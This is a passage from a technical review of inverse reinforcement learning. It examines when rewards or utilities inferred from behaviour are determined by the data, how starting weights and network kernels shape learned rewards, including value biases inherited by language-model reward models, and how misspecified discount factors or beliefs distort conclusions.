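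Troussard and colleagues describe the log-likelihood as concave and give its gradient as the difference in feature totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this holds when moment matching and likelihood are equivalent, which is the case with unlimited data, and also with finite data if neither the transitions nor the starting state is random. Otherwise the two objectives differ by a term that reflects chance in the transitions, and the log-likelihood may not be concave. In their counterexample, with two adjustable rewards and a single recorded run, two settings have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, and the setting halfway between them has a higher loss of 1.64.

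Without concavity, gradient ascent might stop at a false peak, and the start could then affect the fit as well as the shaping part. This can't happen if the reward has a separate number for every state and action. Whenever the policy's probabilities in a recorded state differ from the observed frequencies, the observer can change the rewards in that state while keeping their average under the current policy fixed. To first order, this moves the choice probabilities in that state towards the observed frequencies and leaves those in other states unchanged, which raises the likelihood. Gradient ascent can therefore stop only where the policy matches the record. This argument fails with fewer adjustable numbers, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether maximising the likelihood is computationally feasible when transitions are random.

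They also describe removing the flat directions from the weights before calculating the loss, which keeps moment matching and avoids the drift. The learned reward then has no component in those directions, so this also discards the shaping part of the starting reward.

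## Neural reward models and the networks they start from

A reward computed by a neural network can depend on its starting weights for three reasons. Some changes to the reward may not affect how well it fits the data, as with a table of rewards. The objective may have several stationary points, where the gradient is zero and gradient ascent stops. Training may also end before the data have had their full effect on the reward.

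With α = 2, the commuter who changes trains on 73% of mornings must find changing better by two minutes. Suppose a tiny network with a single weight, w, computes this advantage as max(0, w), a standard component of neural networks called a rectified linear unit. If w starts at 1, gradient ascent raises it to 2 and fits the data. If the analyst stops that run too soon, w may have reached only 1.5, which predicts 68%. If w starts at −1, the advantage is 0 and a small change in w doesn't alter it, so w stays at −1 and the network goes on predicting 50%. Even a perfect fit doesn't determine which part of the journey the two minutes come from.

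Reaching a bad stationary point or stopping training too early usually produces a poor fit, so the analyst can try another starting point or train for longer. Neither remedy helps to choose between reward functions that the data cannot distinguish, because the fit is already perfect.

### Whether the likelihood has a single peak

Concavity would rule out false peaks in the likelihood of the demonstrator's recorded choices, but the likelihood is concave only under certain conditions. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove concavity for the soft-optimal model when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the likelihood is an average over everything the demonstrator might do. With a finite record and random transitions, the likelihood can fail to be concave even for such rewards, as the counterexample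 in the previous section showed.

The proof doesn't cover every maximum-likelihood method, either. In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vroman (2014) assumes a different model of choice, in which the demonstrator values the future as a Boltzmann-weighted average over actions. The algorithm starts from random weights and runs for a fixed number of iterations. Vroman notes that the likelihood is differentiable, so the algorithm can follow its gradient, but doesn't prove that the likelihood is concave.

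For nonlinear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point. The average squared gradient over K iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This guarantee holds whether the algorithm finds the best possible reward or gets stuck, as the commuter's network does at w = −1.

When the reward network is very wide, the training objective comes closer to having a single peak. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, study a network with one hidden layer of m units and random starting weights. If m is large, each weight needs to move only slightly, so the reward is almost linear in the weights near the start. The objective then departs from concavity by at most the order of 1/√m, and in the limit of infinite width every stationary point is a global optimum. They leave networks of ordinary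 width to future work, although their experiments use reward networks with two layers of 64 units.

Zhang and colleagues describe their result as recovering the true reward, which seems too strong. Their final bound is on the likelihood, and every shaped version of the true reward has the same likelihood. They assume that the observer already knows the true reward of an action, much like the anchor that econometricians use, but the bound does not cover the distance between rewards. Their proof also replaces the likelihood of the record with the moment-matching objective, and the two are not always equivalent.

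In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) train a network to learn a probability distribution over the reward for each state and action, and they compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages. They look for rewards under which every non-decreasing utility function would rank the demonstrator's returns at least as high as the learner's. Their Theorem 5.6 guarantees an approximate stationary point, with an average squared gradient of at most ε, after on the order of 1/ε² iterations. They state that they do not claim to recover a unique true reward, and that the result depends on the chosen prior and family of distributions. The prior influences the result throughout training, unlike a starting point, and they warn that a poor prior can bias the learned rewards.

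In their robot-control experiments, Zhang and colleagues average the learned policies' returns over three random seeds, and Wu and colleagues average them over five. These averages don't show whether different starting weights led to the same reward function.

### How a network spreads the evidence

A network computes all its rewards from shared weights, so correcting one reward changes others too, whereas correcting an entry in a table of rewards changes only that entry.

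Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the gradient for this case. The difference in occupancy between demonstrator and learner is still the error signal, and backpropagation carries it through the network to the weights. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each reward changes when each weight changes. A step of size κ then moves the weights θ, and to first order the rewards r, as follows:

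θ_{k+1} = θ_k + κ Jᵀ( η^E − η_{r_k} ),  r_{k+1} ≈ r_k + κ J Jᵀ( η^E − η_{r_k} )

The matrix K = J Jᵀ is the kernel. Its entry for two state–action pairs measures how strongly evidence about one changes the reward of the other. For a table, K is the identity matrix, so the update reduces to the plain one.

The occupancy difference is still orthogonal to shaping, but its product with K generally isn't, so training can now change the shaping part of the reward. If K stays fixed and is invertible, training ends at the consistent reward closest to the initial one, under a distance that K defines. The architecture therefore affects which of the equally well-fitting rewards is learned.

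In the two-state example from the previous section, suppose the network passes half of every correction on to one related entry. It might treat staying in A and staying in B as similar, or it might treat the two actions available in the same state as similar. Starting from a reward of zero everywhere, the runs end here:

| What the network shares | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Preference for switching in A |
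|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a table) | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Between the two "stay" actions | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Between actions in the same state | −0.29 | −0.36 | 0.79 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

All three runs use the same data and starting reward, and all three learned rewards reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The last column applies when both actions in A lead to the same state, so the true preference is zero. Sharing between the "stay" actions nearly doubles the false preference for switching, and sharing within a state reverses it.

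Sharing information across states is also the reason to use a network or features. Vroman observes that methods with a separate reward for each state are inaccurate in regions the demonstrator never visited, while methods based on features can learn from demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. However, the estimates in unvisited regions then depend on which states the analyst's features or the network represents as similar.

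The kernel also determines how fast the start fades. Consider ordinary regression with squared error, a fixed kernel and very small steps. In a direction where the kernel on the training data multiplies errors by λ, the gap between the learned function f and its target f* after training time t is

f_t − f* = e^{−λt} ( f_0 − f* )

If λt = 5, less than 1% of the starting gap remains, but if λt = 0.05, 95% of it does. If λ = 0, the gap never shrinks. A single run can therefore have finished learning in some directions and barely begun in others, and a good overall fit may hide this.

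*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) restates the effect as a change in the function to be learned. Under a fixed kernel, starting from f_0 and learning f* has the same generalisation error as starting from zero and learning f* − f_0, so a random start adds a random function to what the network has to learn. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proves that this worsens generalisation. Mirrored initialisation avoids the problem by making the network's starting output zero. But it leaves the kernel unchanged, and in the two-state example the kernel alone reversed a preference.

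In networks of ordinary width, K changes as the weights move, so these formulas are only a guide to a short stretch of training.

### What comparisons leave free

A reward model for a language model usually starts as a language model itself. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single score, then train the network on pairs of responses that people have compared. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ for a prompt x is

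P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z})

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves every probability unchanged. This is the one-step counterpart of potential shaping. The arbitrary constant is a problem when combining several reward models, because the median of scores with different constants is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

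The constant C(x) can't change which response a model ranks higher. If one reward model scores "love" above "freedom" as an answer to some question and another does the opposite, C(x) can't account for the disagreement. The kernel may explain it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a single comparison changes the score of a response the model has never seen. They hold the network's hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the final scoring layer. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the representations of the preferred and rejected responses and h̄ for that of the unseen response. With learning rate κ, the unseen response's score changes by

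Δr = κ · σ( r⁻ − r⁺ ) · ⟨ h̄, h⁺ − h⁻ ⟩

The middle factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. The inner product is the kernel, and it is computed entirely from representations inherited from the language model. Suppose h⁺ − h⁻ = (1, 0) in two different models. If one represents "love" as (0.8, 0.6) and "freedom" as (0.2, 1), the comparison raises the reward for "love" four times as much as the reward for "freedom". If the other model has these vectors swapped, the same comparison favours "freedom".

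In this setting, Razin and colleagues also prove that the scoring layer's starting values stop affecting how it ranks responses, provided that some choice of weights for the layer ranks all the training pairs correctly. The layer's weights grow without limit in a direction that depends only on the training pairs' representations. The only part of the starting point that still affects the ranking is the part that training held fixed.

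An implicit reward model, by contrast, scores a response by how much training has raised its probability, β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is usually the model before training. If all training responses are single tokens and the representations are fixed, the difference in score between two tokens absent from the training data stays at zero however long training runs.

The contrast is just as large when training can change all the weights. Starting from each of four small language models, Razin and colleagues trained a reward model with a scoring layer and an implicit reward model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a scoring layer were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The two models in each pair had the same starting network, data and loss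 function, and differed only in how they computed the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier varied the starting network while keeping its design fixed. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for each task had nearly equal accuracy on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

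### Ten reward models and two base families

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, to see whether a reward model's starting network affects the values it expresses. Four of the models start from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family.

In their method, exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to a question, which gives a complete ranking without sampling. They asked 54 versions of essentially one question, half like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. To save computation, they scored only words from two psychological dictionaries in the main statistical comparison. One dictionary covers agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success")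 and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves, a draw from the group with the higher mean would beat a draw from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups differ on average but overlap a lot.

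The preference is also relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 2.3 agency words but still more communion words, at 3.7.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B gives relatively more probability to communion words and Llama 3.2 3B to agency words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers also treated the difference in log probability between two models as an implicit reward, weighted to discount tokens that neither would produce. When they subtracted Gemma's log probability from Llama's, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

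### Training on identical comparisons

The ten public models differ in other ways besides their base, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings, and scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 steps.

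When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off with more than half of the 9,578 steps still to go. The Gemma-based model moved towards agency words and the Llama-based model towards communion words, but the gap never closed.

Christian and colleagues then trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but using more of them narrowed the gap, and they estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate it. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leans towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted even at 106,000 comparisons. During the Skywork run, Qwen's preference for communion seemed, if anything, to grow.

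Two public reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

These runs don't fully separate the amount of evidence from the length of training. Each made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so a run with 13,000 comparisons took about 1,600 steps and one with 106,000 comparisons took about 13,000 steps. The Skywork run plateaued, which suggests that stopping too early isn't the whole explanation. But all the runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This may limit how much the inherited representations can change, and training all the weights might close more of the gap.

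The most likely explanation is that the preference data lacks some comparisons, and the reward model fills the gaps using representations inherited from its base model. People who compare chatbot responses presumably say little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the ranking of those words depends on how the reward model generalises from other comparisons. If so, more data would help by covering more of the relevant cases. Christian and colleagues don't test this mechanism directly, and they call for interpretability research to find out how the values carry over. Their runs also don't isolate pretraining data as the cause, since Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size and instruction tuning as well.

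All the base models in the study are open models from 2024, so we can't tell from the results how large the effect is in newer models or in the reward models that leading companies use internally. The trained models were small, and the training curves come from a single prompt. Christian and colleagues infer the consequences for chatbots from the top-scoring words, without training a chatbot on each reward model.

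There appears to be no direct replication yet. The closest independent evidence is a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues, which Christian and colleagues cite as concurrent work. It tracks how language models' trade-offs between values change during training on human feedback. In that study too, the gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not close.

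## Which conclusions hold for every consistent utility

A demonstrator's choices support a statement about their preferences only if the statement is true of every utility function in the feasible set. If it is true of only some, whether it holds for the learned function depends on the starting utility, the step size or the coordinates, because these affect which function the algorithm returns.

### Testing a claim on the whole set

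Analysts often check a result by running the algorithm again from other starting points. If two runs produce utilities that fit equally well but a conclusion holds for only one of them, the data don't support that conclusion. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because a few runs reach only a few of the consistent utilities. In the two-lottery problem, small steps from three starts gave U(1) values of 1.471, 1.077 and 0.558. Large steps gave exactly 1 every time, even though U(1) can be anything between 0 and 2 in the triangle of consistent values. Lazzati and Metelli's finding about shape and location also rests on three starts, so it can't establish that the data determine the shape.

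Optimisation can prove what restarts can't. Suppose the claim is that the demonstrator would choose lottery A over lottery B. The relevant quantity is the difference in expected utility:

D(U) = Σ_y U(y) ( η_A(y) − η_B(y) )

If the smallest value of D over the feasible set is positive, A is better under every consistent utility. If D is negative for some utilities in the set and positive for others, the data do not determine whether A is better. Because D is linear in U and the feasible set has flat sides, finding the smallest value of D is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with thousands of unknowns.

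The analyst can add one unknown for the value of each combination of state, step and accumulated return, instead of listing every policy the demonstrator could have followed. Each unknown must be at least as large as the value of every action available at that combination, and the value at the start must not exceed the demonstrator's expected utility.

In the two-lottery problem, the region for U(1) and U(1.5) is a triangle, and a linear function over a triangle has its extremes at the corners:

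| Comparison | D | At (0, 0) | At (0, ⅔) | At (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between 1 and 2, against a sure 1.5 | 1 + 0.5U(1) − U(1.5) | 1 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 2, against a sure 1 | 1 − U(1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The corner (2, 2) is not in the set, because U must increase. Every consistent utility therefore favours the coin flip between 1 and 2, but the coin flip between 0 and 2 remains undecided.

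The same conclusion has a two-line proof. Subtract 2U(1) + U(1.5) from both sides of the constraint 3U(1.5) ≤ 2 + 2U(1):

2 ( U(1.5) − U(1) ) ≤ 2 − U(1.5)

Since U(2) = 2, the utility rises at least twice as much between 1.5 and 2 as it does between 1 and 1.5.

The demonstrator is therefore risk-seeking across these three returns, which rules out any utility that is concave throughout. They might still be risk-averse between those returns, for example by preferring a sure 1.2 to a coin flip between 1 and 1.4. At lower returns, the data don't determine their attitude to risk, because U(0.5) can lie anywhere between 0 and U(1).

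Economists apply the same test to predictions. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that the data can determine how people would respond to some changes without determining their preferences, because all the consistent preferences imply the same response. For responses that the data only narrow down, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) optimises over everything consistent with the data. If the outcome is a single number, such as average welfare, its possible values form an interval under mild conditions, so one minimisation and one maximisation are enough to find the endpoints.

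Kalouptsidi and colleagues use this method to re-examine a 2007 study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. That study found that subsidies to export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies to the cost of entering the export market gave the lowest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirm this ranking under weaker assumptions than the original ones. But the ranking still assumes that a firm's scrap value, what it recovers when it stops exporting, is the same in every state. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could give the highest return.

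### Checking one utility at a time

CATY-UL, the algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli built alongside TRACTOR-UL, tests whether a particular utility belongs to the feasible set. The analyst supplies the utility, a tolerance Δ and the recorded runs. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It reads off the utility's values on a grid of returns.
2. It estimates how often the demonstrator obtains each return, and from this the demonstrator's expected utility.
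3. It finds the best attainable expected utility by planning with the estimated transition probabilities, keeping track of the reward collected so far.
4. It subtracts the demonstrator's expected utility from the best attainable one, adds up the differences over all environments, and accepts the utility if the total is at most Δ.

Theorem 5.1 guarantees that, with enough data, this procedure has a high probability of correctly classifying every utility whose non-compatibility is below Δ − ε or above Δ + ε. It may accept or reject utilities between these limits. For example, with Δ = 0.04 and ε = 0.005, the limits are 0.035 and 0.045. The linear utility has a non-compatibility of 0.050 in the two-lottery problem, so with enough data the algorithm rejects it with high probability. The concave and convex starting utilities, at 0.037 and 0.038, fall between the limits, so the theorem does not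 guarantee how they are classified.

Testing one utility requires on the order of N²H²/ε² recorded runs per environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. Using one set of runs to classify every utility in a family correctly requires N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. With two steps, one environment, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 400 and 640,000 runs, up to constant factors. An analyst who wants to optimise over all the accepted utilities needs the guarantee for the whole family, because optimisation tends to select utilities that the algorithm has wrongly accepted.

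A conclusion that holds for every utility in the feasible set can also fail when the tolerance is positive. Take U(1) = 1.9 and U(1.5) = 1.96. This utility rises by 0.06 between 1 and 1.5 but by only 0.04 between 1.5 and 2, so it is risk-averse there. Its non-compatibility is just 0.008, because it is so flat above 1 that choosing the wrong lottery loses very little utility. With Δ = 0.01, the analyst can therefore no longer claim that every accepted utility is risk-seeking at the top, only that the lower rise exceeds the upper one by at most 5Δ, or 0.05.

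### What choices determine about rewards

Some features are the same for every reward function consistent with a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour. One is the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the value of the state in which the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that the choice probabilities give it directly, as α log π(a|s). The commuter's advantages are therefore −0.63 and −2.63 under every consistent reward, including the simplest. Both are negative because the value of being at home includes the bonus for keeping both options open.

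All consistent rewards also give the same ranking of policies in the same environment, because they differ only by potential shaping. If the observer knows α, the differences in expected return between policies are the same as well.

But the reward for any single state and action can be any number, because the observer can choose the potential freely. In the two-state example, the learned rewards included a penalty for switching out of B that the true reward lacked, yet they implied the same behaviour. So the conclusion "this agent dislikes switching" does not hold for every consistent reward, even though the agent's advantages show exactly how strongly it prefers to stay.

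Whether the learned reward can predict a response to change depends on the kind of change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the response is determined if rewards change by known amounts, but generally not if the transition probabilities change. The commuter's original and shaped rewards illustrate this. The table gives the share of mornings on which the commuter would change trains:

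| Change | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| The direct train costs 5 more minutes | 97% | 97% |
| The rewards for the second leg grow by 10% | 40% | 73% |
| The commuter catches the connection 70% of the time instead of 80% | 27% | 73% |

Adding a known number of minutes affects both rewards equally, but a percentage change doesn't, because the shaped reward puts the whole penalty on setting out and leaves none on the second leg to increase. This also means that under the shaped reward the commuter has no reason to care about a less reliable connection.

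### When the ambiguity matters

Whether ambiguity is a problem depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a formal framework. Let f be the model that turns a reward function into observed behaviour, and let g turn a reward function into the answer that an application needs, such as the best policy in some environment. The behaviour is informative enough for the application if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

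f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Rewards that produce the same behaviour must also give the same answer. This requirement applies the whole-set test to every possible demonstrator at once, before any data is collected.

To apply it, they work out which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of policies. When the reward can depend on the next state, these changes are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping their average the same. For instance, the commuter's reward of −20 for setting out could become −10 for arriving in time for the connection and −60 for arriving late, since 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−60) = −20.

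Their results, for environments in which the agent can reach every state, give the following answers:

| What the application needs | Strictly optimal demonstrator | Soft-optimal or Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| The best policies in the same environment | Only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action | Determined |
| The ranking of all policies in the same environment | Not determined | Determined |
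| The best policies from a different starting state | Only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action | Determined |
| The best policies under any other transitions or discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Lazzati and Metelli ask a similar question about three uses of a learned utility function: predicting what the demonstrator would do in a new environment, acting on the demonstrator's behalf, and assessing how much a given behaviour is worth to the demonstrator. For each use, they construct an example in which two utilities fit the demonstrations perfectly but give different answers.

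Proposition 4.1 concerns prediction when the transition probabilities change. In their example, the demonstrator takes an action that gives each of four returns with equal probability:

| Return | Chance under the chosen action | Chance under the rejected action | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

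The choice requires U(1) ≥ U(0.25) + U(0.75), which both utilities satisfy. If the rejected action instead gave a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, it would be worth 0.597 under both utilities. The demonstrator's usual action is worth 0.505 under U₁ and 0.748 under U₂, so the demonstrator would switch only under U₁.

The whole-set test identifies when predictions can fail in the way the proposition describes. Suppose the rejected action now gives a return of 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Across the feasible set, the usual action is worth between a quarter and a half of U(1). Every consistent utility therefore predicts that the demonstrator stays with the usual action if p is at most 0.25 and switches if p is above 0.5. Between those limits, the prediction depends on which consistent utility is used. Before the observed choice, the upper limit would have been 0.75, so this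 one demonstration halved the uncertain range.

Proposition 4.2 shows that a change of rewards can cause the same problem, even for nearly identical utilities. The demonstrator prefers an even chance of 1 or nothing to a 90% chance of 0.5 and a 10% chance of 1.5. Two utilities consistent with this choice both have U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, but one has U(1) = 0.9 and the other U(1) = 0.8. Under the new rewards, the demonstrator's usual action gives an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5, worth 0.8 under both utilities. The alternative gives a 90% chance of 1, worth 0.81 under the first utility and 0.72 under the second. The two utilities therefore predict opposite choices, but acting on the wrong one would lose at most 0.08 in utility, on a scale with a range of 2.

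Acting on someone's behalf can go much worse. Proposition 4.3 underlies the earlier example of an assistant that takes a 9% chance of 1 instead of a sure 0.5. Optimising the learned utility more carefully wouldn't help, because the gamble is already exactly optimal under it. However, the demonstrator's action is optimal under every consistent utility, so an assistant that breaks ties in favour of that action avoids the loss in this environment.

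For assessing behaviour, Lazzati and Metelli measure the disagreement between two utilities by the largest difference in expected utility over all policies:

d(U₁, U₂) = max over π of | J^π(U₁) − J^π(U₂) |

This is never more than the largest gap between the two utilities at any attainable return. Proposition 4.4 uses the earlier problem in which three actions lead with certainty to 0, 1 and 2 and the demonstrator takes 2. All consistent utilities agree on the value of that choice, but U(1) can lie anywhere on the scale, so the distance between two of them can be 1, and in fact can be arbitrarily close to 2.

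### Wrong discount factors, dynamics and models

A conclusion that holds throughout the feasible set still depends on the assumptions that define the set. If the assumed model of choice is wrong, the set may not contain the true utility or reward.

If the observer assumes twice the true α for a soft-optimal demonstrator, the learned rewards double, up to shaping, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong α is the only error in the soft-optimal model that always preserves the ranking, and that the same is true of a wrong β in the Boltzmann model. A wrong α matters more for utilities, because their values are fixed at both ends of the scale and so cannot be rescaled.

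The Boltzmann model performs better if the observer needs only the best policies. It gives the right ones whenever the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the formula, because under the model the most frequent actions in a state are always the best. The strictly optimal model doesn't tolerate comparable deviations from its assumptions.

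None of the three models guarantees the right answer if the discount factor is wrong. Consider a person who is indifferent about taking a loan that gives 90 euros now and takes back 100 a year later. Let x be how much they like or dislike borrowing in itself. Indifference means that

x + 90 − 100γ = 0

From the same behaviour, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 infers x = −1, a dislike of borrowing, while one who assumes γ = 0.91 infers x = +1, a liking for it. The loan's payments are pure potential shaping when γ = 0.9, with a potential of 100 for being in debt. With any other discount factor, the two large payments no longer cancel.

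*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had thought it presumably would give one, but left the question open. The 2024 paper compares two rewards by removing shaping and redistribution from each, scaling what remains to length one, and halving the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the learned and true rewards can be about 0.5 apart. Errors in the discount factor are likely with real people, because much of the behavioural evidence suggests that they don't discount at a constant rate.

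They also show that small errors in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1. For example, a commuter with α = 2 who prefers changing trains by a hundredth of a minute changes on 50.1% of mornings. If the observer records 49.9%, the learned ranking is the reverse of the true one. The commuter loses only a hundredth of a minute from this mistake, but the distance doesn't reflect that because it scales every reward to the same length. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean that small errors usually have serious consequences.

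In an earlier paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also construct a worst case in which a tiny error in the model of the human causes a large error in the inferred reward. But they prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the average divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour, provided that the log-probability of each action curves downwards sufficiently as a function of those parameters (strong log-concavity). In simulations and in a lunar-landing game with 10 human players, the learned reward improved as the model of the demonstrator did.

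Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. The experiments by Hong and colleagues also had only one unknown number to learn, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. The two sets of results are compatible. The loan example also has one unknown, and the error in x is exactly 100 times the error in γ. Better estimates of γ therefore steadily improve the estimate of x, but γ has to be estimated very accurately before even the sign of x is reliable.

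### Preferences, decision rules and beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it acts on what it wants, so an observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator makes decisions cannot learn this from the same behaviour. For example, three explanations perfectly fit a person who takes a sure 50 euros over a gamble. The person may value the sure amount more and choose what they value most, value the gamble more and always choose what they value least, or have no preference and simply follow a rule of taking sure amounts.

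More demonstrations don't necessarily help, because an agent that minimises U behaves exactly like one that maximises −U in every environment. As Skalse and Abate describe the result, learning the reward and the decision rule together from one stream of data always permits degenerate solutions, even if we prefer pairs that are jointly simple. For example, a perfect maximiser rewarded for doing whatever it did takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, while an accurate account of a person's values and biases could well be more complicated.

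Researchers have tried to get around the problem by using other information. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks but, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a demonstrator has can sometimes infer the reward more accurately than from an optimal demonstrator. These approaches are useful in practice, but they are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's point, since the extra knowledge has to come from outside the behaviour.

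Lazzati and Metelli's requirement that utility increases with the return is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the perverse minimiser as soon as someone takes a sure 60 euros over a sure 50. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption for money, but an observer who doesn't know what the demonstrator is trying to obtain may have no equally safe starting point.

A person's choices also depend on what they believe will happen. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Without it, there are far more unknowns than the observer can determine from behaviour. In the earlier count with 10 states and 3 actions, the observer would also have to infer 270 independent probabilities describing the agent's beliefs about transitions, using only the policy's 20.

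The commuter example shows that a small error in belief can look like a preference. If the commuter believes the probability of catching the connection is q, changing trains has an expected value of −80 + 40q, which is below the direct train's −50 when q is less than 0.75. The true probability is 0.8, so a commuter who underestimates it by slightly more than 0.05 takes the direct train every day, even without disliking changes or uncertainty.

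Sometimes the observer can instead assume preferences and learn beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The study assumes that a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, where players serve then reveals how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. This works because the aim of a tennis game is hardly in doubt.

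Where neither beliefs nor preferences are certain, an analyst can still ask how wrong an assumption would have to be before a conclusion fails. In the two-lottery problem, the chosen action gives a return of 2 with probability 0.1 and a return of 1 with probability 0.4. Suppose the demonstrator believed the probability of 2 to be 0.1 + x and that of 1 to be 0.4 − x. The choice then requires

0.3U(1.5) ≤ 0.2 + 2x + (0.2 − x) U(1)

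The true chance of the top return was 10%. If the demonstrator thought it was below 15% (x < 0.05), every consistent utility still rises more between 1.5 and 2 than between 1 and 1.5, so the conclusion that the demonstrator is risk-seeking holds. At 15%, the linear utility fits as well, because both lotteries then appear to have the same average return of 1.40.

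## More environments, or a stated rule for choosing one utility

An analyst who doesn't want the starting point to decide the result can collect data that rule out more of the utility functions consistent with the observed behaviour, or state in advance how to choose among those that remain.

### How a second environment reveals shaping

The discount factor and where each action leads determine whether the extra terms in potential shaping cancel, so a reward that is pure shaping in one environment usually isn't pure shaping in another.

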